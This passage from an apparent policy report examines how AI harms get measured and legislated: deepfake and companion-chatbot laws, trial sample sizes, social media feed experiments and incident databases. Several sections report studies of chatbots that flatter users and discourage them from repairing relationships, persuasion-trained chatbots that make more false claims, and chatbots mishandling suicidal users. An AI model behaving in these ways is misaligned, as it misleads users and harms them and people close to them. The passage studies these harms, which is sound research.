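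Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the study of the hungry girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists their attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original study and an estimated 0% in the replication, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's design with 1,835 Americans, more than 15 times the original sample, and found no effect for one child or for eight.

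*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) may explain why people believe that identified victims prompt action. Across five studies with 7,996 people, identified victims affected how donors felt but not how much they gave. The research closest to lawmaking is *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which measured support for policies as well as donations and volunteering. It found no advantage for appeals about one person over appeals about many.

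Popular accounts based on this psychology therefore have little support. The experiments don't settle how legislators behave, since a senator facing a bereaved parent is in a different position from a study participant with five dollars. But an identified victim has practical advantages even if nobody feels more for one person than for a thousand. She can sue, testify at a hearing and give journalists a specific event to report. She also belongs to Olson's small group, because she has lost enough to spend years on the cause.

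### Sexual deepfakes, 2017 to 2026

Deepfake pornography had identifiable victims from the start, but Congress was slow to criminalize it. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Virginia outlawed sharing such material without consent in 2019, and Congress made it a federal crime in 2025.

Two events brought the issue of fake sexual images to Congress. In October 2023, students in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, were found to have made fake nude images of girls at their schools. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one drew tens of millions of views before the platform removed it. Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Aledo faked images of her, could not get Snapchat to remove them for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator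 Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the Aledo images and more than seven years after the first deepfakes.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty. In Wilson's terms, this looks like entrepreneurial politics without the usual industry opposition, because Meta, Snap and TikTok all supported the bill. Removing images on request costs them little, and no company wants to defend the material. Civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the process to remove lawful posts, but they had few allies.

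Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so the duty was not yet in force when images made with Grok that undressed real people began to spread on X at the end of December 2025. Other authorities acted within weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one two days later. The European Commission opened its DSA case on 26 January. By then, X had said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

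Governments took years to write laws on sexual deepfakes but only about a month to start using their powers in the Grok episode. The scale of that episode explains part of the difference, but by 2026 most of these regulators also had laws to apply and little need to persuade anyone that the images were wrong. Regulators can open an investigation quickly after an event only if a legislature has already passed a law they can apply.

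### Chatbots and suicide

Legislators responded faster to suicides linked to chatbots, although the chatbot's role in these deaths is much harder to establish. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Its law requires these chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

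In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced a similar bill, SB 243, in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, less than a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The bill was introduced before Raine died, so his case can't have prompted it, but may have helped it pass its last votes.

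SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If operators know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and they must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

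On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies had lobbied against it. Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban for minors. The deaths led legislators to pass both bills, and the companies' lobbying may have influenced which one became law, though Newsom's objection was also reasonable.

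Curl and Rozenshtein explain that the link between chatbots and psychological harm is hard to prove because many things affect a person's mental health, heavy use can look like addiction, and the companies suspected of causing harm often control the data that would show it. Legislators acted anyway, because they could require a crisis procedure without deciding what had caused any particular death. They have done less about the worry that chatbots are gradually replacing human relationships, which SB 243 addresses mainly through reminders to children.

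Researchers tend to pick focusing events that led to laws, which makes it easy to overstate the influence of such events. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. The case also had an identifiable victim, a specific date and wide coverage, but no government passed a companion-chatbot law in the following two years. By the time Garcia sued, far more teenagers were using such products, and she was willing to campaign in public.

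### What the count of state laws can show

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150 of them. Curl and Rozenshtein take these totals from a legislative tracking service and sort AI harms into six groups. The table shows what they report for each group.

| Harm | Examples of laws enacted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes in nearly all states, election deepfakes in over half | Courts blocked election laws in two states |
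| Biased decisions | Colorado's AI Act; an Illinois law on hiring | Colorado delayed its act; Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill |
| Privacy and surveillance | A California law covering personal data in AI output | Few states restrict police use of facial recognition |
| Jobs and inequality | Tennessee's protection of artists' voices | Most states have only set up advisory groups |
| Security | California and New York laws on the most advanced AI models | Developers' duties are largely to publish safety plans and report incidents |
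| Psychological harm | Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York | Free speech objections; cause hard to prove |

Every kind of harm in the table is covered by a law somewhere, so the table doesn't show that states ignore diffuse harms. But the narrower laws do tend to protect people who could be named. Tennessee's law helps a singer whose voice has been cloned but not an office worker whose employer has replaced her with software. The laws on advanced AI models are the clearest exception, because they aim to prevent catastrophes that have not yet happened and so have no victims. California also passed a law in 2024 requiring large AI developers to help people identify AI-generated content, which protects trust in general more than any particular person. The state later postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

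The totals can't show whether measurable harms have an advantage, because Curl and Rozenshtein do not divide the 1,200 bills or the 150 laws by harm. Counting the laws on each harm would not be enough. If legislators passed 40 of 200 bills on sexual deepfakes and 10 of 50 on job losses, there would be four times as many deepfake laws, but both kinds of bill would have passed at the same rate, one in five. A test would also need the number of bills introduced on each harm, and preferably the date when somebody first documented that harm.

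A tally also counts a minor amendment the same as a major statute, and it includes laws that have not taken effect. Colorado's AI Act requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The governor signed it in May 2024, but it had still not taken effect when Curl and Rozenshtein published their paper in March 2026.

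## Can harm to trust and social cohesion be measured?

Australian ministers could cite A$2.7 billion in losses when they argued for the scams bill, but nobody had a comparable figure for misinformation. This is partly because, if false content or AI lowers trust in institutions, the change in each person is probably tiny. Detecting such a small change takes very large studies, even when millions of people share it.

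### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually express changes in attitudes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose a trial assigns people at random to two equal groups, exposes one group to the thing under study and compares the average answers. Chance alone will make the averages differ, typically by about √(2/n) standard deviations when each group has n people. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the effect has to be about 2.8 times that size. If the effect is d standard deviations, then d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so each group needs about 16/d² people.

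An effect of half a standard deviation therefore needs only 64 people in each group, but an effect of 0.02 needs 40,000.

A shift of 0.02 standard deviations can still matter across a whole country. Suppose trust in elections follows a bell curve among 200 million adults, and the roughly 4.6 million who are more than two standard deviations below the average would reject any result they disliked. If everyone's trust then fell by 0.02 standard deviations, about 220,000 more people would drop below that level of trust and reject results they disliked.

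| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Extra people past the line, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 2.6 million |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 570,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 110,000 |

The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount and that people past the line behave differently. It also applies to benefits, so a small undetected gain in trust from another source could cancel the loss. It is a good reason not to treat a 1,000-person trial that found no effect as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that any harm exists. A campaigner could use it to make almost any influence look alarming.

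### When the comparison group changes too

Recruiting more people doesn't help if the exposure also affects the people who are supposed to be unexposed. In 2010 researchers tested messages encouraging people to vote in a trial of 61 million Facebook users. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up by the same team, the messages led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 to vote because of messages their friends had received. Almost all of this indirect effect came through close friends. The researchers detected it only because they also compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who did not.

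Harm to trust could spread in the same way. Suppose a chatbot lowers each user's trust by d, and that universal use would lower everyone's trust by a further s through conversations, news coverage and politics. If half of a community uses the chatbot in a trial, and the indirect effect is proportional to use, users' trust falls by d + s/2 and non-users' trust by s/2. The difference between the groups is d, although universal use would lower trust by d + s. If s is most of the harm, the trial will miss most of the harm, and a bigger trial will only estimate d more precisely.

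Trials of social media feeds have a similar difficulty. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm rewards some kinds of post, so people write more of them. Those posts then also appear in the chronological feed that researchers use for comparison.

Researchers can get around part of this by randomising whole towns. But the sample size is then the number of towns, and by the formula above, 100 towns in each group could reliably reveal only an effect of 0.4 standard deviations or more, measured across towns. People in different towns also use the same platforms and watch the same national news, and researchers can't avoid that by randomising whole countries.

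### Three months on Facebook

The largest attempt to measure what social media does to politics took place around the 2020 US election. Academics and Meta staff changed volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds and surveyed the volunteers about their attitudes. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to 23 December. For half of them, the researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

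The formula above implies that a trial of that size should reliably detect effects of about 0.04. The team put the smallest effect it could reliably detect on affective polarisation at 0.019. The trial was probably more sensitive than the formula implies because the team had asked participants the same questions beforehand, and people's earlier answers account for most of the differences between them. If three months of a different feed had changed polarisation by about 0.02, the trial could have detected it.

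In one experiment, some Facebook and Instagram users got posts in reverse chronological order. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, from a low base, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Yet *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, by Guess and colleagues, reports no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom had political advertisements removed from their feeds for six weeks. This had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or the perceived legitimacy of the election.

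These results are strong evidence that changing the feed in these ways does little within a few months, but much weaker evidence that social media has done little harm. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture effects built up over years. Most participants had been on Facebook for a long time, and politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the studies, said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the role of social media is "potentially overstated", but that it may still have created polarisation in the past.

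The ordinary feed used as the comparison is also in dispute. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during that period.

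The criticism is fair but limited. Even if the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and lasted throughout the trial, the normal algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and neither figure measures attitudes. The episode does show that a platform can change what researchers are studying without telling the public when or how.

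### Moving the feed on X

Later researchers found a way to experiment without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some users and added more such posts for others. The change began after three days of normal use and lasted a week.

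Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* reports that people who saw hostile content less often were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw it more often were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers say shifts of this size equal about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States.

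That comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is. The plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, though the two experiments give some support for a real effect because their results shifted in opposite directions by similar amounts. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, and by then the changes in anger and sadness that users reported while scrolling had disappeared. Nobody knows whether the warmth lasted a month.

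The result doesn't contradict the Meta studies. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from people with similar politics, regardless of topic, and most of those posts were not about politics. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and removed about nine-tenths of them from the first group's feeds.

The most informative study of a platform's own algorithm is Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters already used the algorithmic feed. Among the rest, the views of those who switched to it moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those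 who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect. While it was on, users had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain why Meta's chronological feed had so little effect in 2020, since a user who turns off an algorithm still follows the accounts they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues accept they can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't record.

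X's algorithm did not change affective polarisation in either direction. This only appears to conflict with the other X experiment, in which Piccardi and colleagues tested a feed of their own design that was much more extreme in one respect than any setting X offers.

Some researchers go further and pay people to leave a platform altogether. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes one such trial, run during the 2022 French presidential election, and combines it with earlier ones. Quitting Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Detecting an effect that small takes about 6,400 people in each group, and researchers had to combine several studies to establish it. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reviews experiments on false beliefs, which have had mixed results, and notes that political misinformation is a tiny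 part of what people see.

### Chatbots that argue

Persuasion by chatbots is easier to study, because a researcher can run an experiment that measures participants' opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, did this with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual.

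These percentages compare one chatbot's effect with another's, so if an ordinary model moves opinion by 1 point, one that is 51% more persuasive moves it by about 1.5 points.

In a companion study in Nature, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points.

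These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for a study. The effect on a country also depends on exposure. If a conversation moves a voter by four points and one voter in 100 has such a conversation, the national average moves by 0.04 points, which no poll could detect. Exposure could rise if a campaign or a chatbot maker built persuasion into a product that people already use every day.

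Persuasion is also not obviously a harm, since someone who hears good arguments and changes their mind has lost nothing. More troublingly, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Accuracy is a useful proxy measure because a regulator can count false statements without deciding which opinions voters ought to hold. AI companies could do the same in the manipulation tests that some of them already run.

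### Chatbots that flatter

A flattering chatbot can damage a relationship between two people even when only one of them uses it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a personal conflict and either read a chatbot's response to it or discussed it with one. Some chatbots readily took the user's side and others did not. Participants who got the flattering version were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% among those who read a response and by 10% among those who had a real conversation.

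The flattering chatbots' responses mentioned the other person less often and took less account of that person's point of view. Even so, participants rated these responses as better, trusted the chatbots more and were more likely to want to use them again. Users who prefer the chatbot that harms their relationships are unlikely to complain about it, and its maker has a commercial reason not to fix it.

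The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from real conversations, which are closer to normal use. But it measures what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. The experiment also left out the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot and may be waiting for an apology. Tan's network picture of society is meant to include that person. Researchers could measure this harm by recruiting couples or pairs of friends, assigning one of each pair to a flattering chatbot and surveying both a few months later. That would cost more than a survey experiment, but the method is straightforward.

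### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Fakes may also make it easier for guilty people to deny real evidence, an effect that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw made-up responses from the politicians. Some responses claimed that the story was fake.

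*The Liar's Dividend* found that politicians who falsely called written reports against them fake kept more support, including among voters of the other party. These claims mostly failed when the evidence was a video. The paper also found that they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The five experiments averaged about 3,000 participants each. Even with only two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, and a single false denial in a survey might lower trust in the media by far less. Participants also saw just one such claim, whereas voters may hear them for years.

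Schiff and colleagues' finding on video may be out of date. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that calling genuine footage fake can discredit it. This is a single experiment with a different design from the several earlier ones, so it doesn't overturn them. But AI video has improved a great deal since Schiff and colleagues collected their data, and people have probably become readier to doubt what they see. Similarly, Müller found that listeners have become worse at recognising real voices.

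These experiments measure how well a lie would work if a politician told it. Measuring how often politicians actually benefit would require a list of cases in which they called real evidence fake, and someone would have to confirm that the evidence in each case was real. Incident databases mostly record what AI systems did, so a politician's lie about an authentic recording would not fit easily in any of them.

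### What trust surveys can attribute

Polls are the obvious way to track trust across a population. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) commissioned a YouGov poll in March for its report on the democratic information environment. Eighty per cent of people were concerned about political misinformation, and 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was real or AI-generated.

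News outlets disagreed about how many people said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reported 48% of the public. Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* reported 48% of those who were concerned, which would be about 38% of adults. Both figures are large, but the ten-point gap between them exceeds most changes in trust that anyone could hope to track.

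A bigger difficulty is that people have to identify the cause of their own distrust to answer the question. Nobody can observe how much they would trust Parliament if they had never seen a false post. Someone angry about a political scandal may blame misinformation because the pollster mentioned it, and people influenced by false posts usually don't know the posts were false. The question also covers all political misinformation, most of which can be made without AI. Full Fact warned in its own report that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication.

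Repeating a neutral question every year avoids the problem of self-diagnosis, but detecting small changes again requires large samples. Two polls of 2,000 people each can reliably detect a change of about 0.09 standard deviations, or about 4.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. Detecting a one-point fall would take about 40,000 people in each poll. Even polls that large would establish only that trust had fallen, not what caused the fall, because elections, prices, wars and scandals change over the same year.

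Economists can sometimes estimate a technology's effects by using the fact that it reached some places before others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in the mid-2000s to estimate its effect on students' mental health. This method is harder to apply to AI chatbots because ChatGPT became available in most of the world almost at once. Italy's regulator blocked it for about four weeks in 2023, but that is probably too short for people's trust in institutions to change.

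### Full Fact's classification

Fact-checkers have to decide what to do about a false claim long before anyone can measure its effects. Full Fact and the University of Westminster therefore tried to classify AI-generated falsehoods by the harm they could plausibly cause, using a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a Westminster researcher who founded Africa Check.

CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a model based on three questions. They are whether the claim, if believed, leaves people with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular consequence, and whether those people have the means and motivation to act on it. How many people are "enough" depends on the consequence. One person can take a fake medicine or attack a neighbour, but it may take thousands to change an election result. The model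 can therefore represent diffuse harms as those that require many believers and measurable harms as those that require few.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applied the model to 112 videos, audio clips, images and chatbot statements that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 94 left a substantially false impression, but only 46 had substantive potential to cause a specific harm. The possible harms fell into eight fields, including unrest, scams, public health, attitudes to the police and wider political attitudes.

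Full Fact sorted 58 possible outcomes by who might suffer. Of these, 39 affected a large part of society or all of it. Ten affected a particular community, such as Muslims or Jews, and eight affected individuals in general, for instance through scams. Only one was aimed at a specific person. A system that acts only when there is an identifiable victim would miss most of these outcomes.

The classification estimates potential damage, not actual damage. Full Fact chose the examples and describes them as a snapshot, so the 41% can't be generalised to all AI misinformation in Britain. The charity's workload doesn't measure prevalence either. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks, but that share depends partly on what its staff pick. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) used a broader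 source, posts on X to which users had attached corrections through Community Notes. This source doesn't depend on one organisation's choices, but it leaves out everything that volunteers didn't notice.

Consistency is a harder problem. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who studied a 2024 trial of the model, in which three fact-checking organisations assessed 100 claims, warned that different people and organisations would struggle to apply it in the same way. CSET's annotators had the same trouble with intangible harms. Two teams could test this by classifying the same 112 items separately and publishing how often they agreed. If they agreed on most of them, regulators could use the method to judge whether a platform had foreseen a risk, which is all the DSA requires for elections.

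### What more data would fix

Missing data is the part of the gap that governments could close fastest. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of its 63 changes or what each one did, and that Facebook stopped updating the dataset they relied on in 2022. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Browser extensions avoid the need for that cooperation, but they reached only 1,256 people who used X on a computer. Chatbot companies hold equivalent records of how often users ask about politics and what answers they get. A legislature could require both kinds of company to log major changes and let outside researchers see the log. The Commission has already fined X partly for obstructing researchers.

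Better access would also make sample size a minor problem. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can put 40,000 people in each group. It could also introduce a new feature in some regions months before others, which would capture some of the effects that pass from user to user, at least where friends live near each other. These experiments still couldn't measure the slow harm that reaches everyone through news and politics, because there is no unaffected group to compare with. Officials will have to rely on proxy measures and judgement for that harm, however much data they have.

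Neither remedy helps when people disagree about whether the effect is bad. Gauthier and colleagues used a credible design to measure a real shift in opinion, but a conservative could reasonably reply that X had merely shown its users arguments that newspapers leave out. A liberal who wants the algorithm regulated would have to argue that any hidden influence on political opinion is wrong, and accept the same rule for an algorithm that moved people to the left. Affective polarisation raises the same difficulty. But few people would defend a chatbot that makes false claims to win an argument, or one that talks its users out of apologising. Both effects are also among the easiest to measure, so legislators who want to regulate diffuse harms could reasonably start with them.

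## Which AI harms get counted as incidents?

Officials who have to judge slow harms by proxy can already use the number of recorded AI incidents, which researchers and journalists often cite as evidence of which dangers are growing. Most of these figures come from three public collections that depend heavily on what the press chooses to cover.

### How three collections find their cases

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its founder, Sean McGregor, had to decide what to call its entries. His slides for a US government workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), list the rejected names. "Accidents" and "failures" didn't cover deliberate harm, and "vulnerabilities, threats, hazards" were "Not event-y".

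The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The harm can be to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an old one. Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that, as of May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents.

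AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". It also accepts controversies, so it can include more complaints without a clear injury. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly requests cases of "demonstrable harm" and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

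The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database.

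The OECD's definition, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) quote in full in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, is the broadest of the three. It defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI "directly or indirectly" leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to "property, communities or the environment".

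The other two collections treat an incident as a single event, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. The OECD's wording is broader, but its software starts from articles about particular events, so in practice it also mostly finds single events.

The AI Incident Database has loosened its rule slightly. The October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* accepts a "traceable episode" as well as a specific event, so a coordinated propaganda campaign can count as one incident. Editors can also now list "epistemic integrity" among the interests harmed. A false video of a candidate qualifies as an incident if it leads to an official complaint. But editors file general trends, and studies that report a pattern without identifying cases, as "issues" rather than incidents.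 The gradual loss of trust in phone calls would be an issue at most.

That rule is reasonable for the database's purpose. McGregor modelled it on aviation, where investigators study each crash so that manufacturers can prevent the next one. An engineer can learn much more from a crash than from a trend. Problems arise when other people use the same records to decide which harms are most common.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

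Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. They expect a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in the United States to pass easily. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

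Nobody has measured how many harms get through each filter. The rates in this table are invented, to show how the filters combine.

| Filter | What has to happen | Acute harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.7 | 0.3 |
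| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| All six | | 0.34 | 0.0009 |

Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter, so a case's overall chance of reaching the database is the product of all six rates. If there were 10,000 real cases of each kind, the database would hold about 3,450 acute harms and nine slow ones, or roughly 380 times as many acute harms.

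The huge gap in the example comes from multiplying six moderate advantages for the acute harm, none greater than 4.5 to one. Fixing one filter therefore doesn't help much. Rewriting the database's definition so that slow harms passed the scope filter as easily as acute ones would raise the number of slow cases from nine to 17. Noticing slow harms as reliably as acute ones would instead raise it to about 40.

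The real ratio could be ten or ten thousand, so this example is no basis for correcting an actual count. But it shows why a database with hardly any slow harms is weak evidence that slow harms are rare.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. A constant bias does cancel out, but this one is probably changing. If more people learned to recognise AI's part in slow harms, and the attribution rate in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the number of records would double without any additional harm. British police figures on AI-assisted fraud have the same weakness.

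### From two cases to ten thousand

Mengesha and colleagues used their method to estimate the yearly number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who had sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To get a minimum for that number, they had a language model pick out the matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate the lowest and highest number of harmful conversations for each.

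For 2024, the model found two entries, both about individual suicides, and counted two harms. For 2025, it found 12 entries and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, which would look like an enormous increase on a chart.

Six of the 12 entries were about people who killed or harmed themselves or thought about suicide. Three described safety tests in which researchers prompted chatbots to give dangerous replies. The last three described general patterns, and two of these account for almost all of the rise.

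One of the two was OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The other was an assessment of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide. Neither reported a new case. OpenAI had measured something that was presumably already happening in 2024, and if it had published the measurement a year earlier, much of the jump would have appeared in that year.

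A count like this also penalises companies for publishing their figures. By May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, so Gemini's users could not add to the total in the same way.

The OECD's monitor had a different problem. Many of its matches were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. Its software processes the news four days at a time, so a lawsuit reported months after a death can become a new entry. After the researchers removed the duplicates and general articles, the count fell from eight to one for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025.

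The true number is almost certainly far higher than any of these counts. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025, and 0.15% of that is well over a million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate that chatbots mishandled about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2025. Even the highest database total, which is inflated, is less than 3% of that estimate.

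### More harm, or more use?

An incident count can also rise because more people are using a product. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, separately from the harm. Exposure here is the number of conversations in which Americans sought help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
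| Conversations the chatbot mishandled (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share mishandled | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so average harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating". They would call it "escalating" if harm per conversation were also rising, "concentrating" if fewer people were exposed but those people fared worse, and "receding" if neither measure were getting worse. After allowing for errors in the estimates, their model gave a 59% chance of "mitigating" and a 10% chance of "escalating", and otherwise could not classify the trend.

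The 0.15% figure comes from one company in late 2025, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot in both years, so their exposure estimate rises only because the number of users did. The 60% failure rate comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which probably go wrong more often than typical ones, so the true number of mishandled conversations may be well below 4 million. The fall in the failure rate is more believable because OpenAI improved its models during 2025, but the evidence for it comes largely from the company itself.

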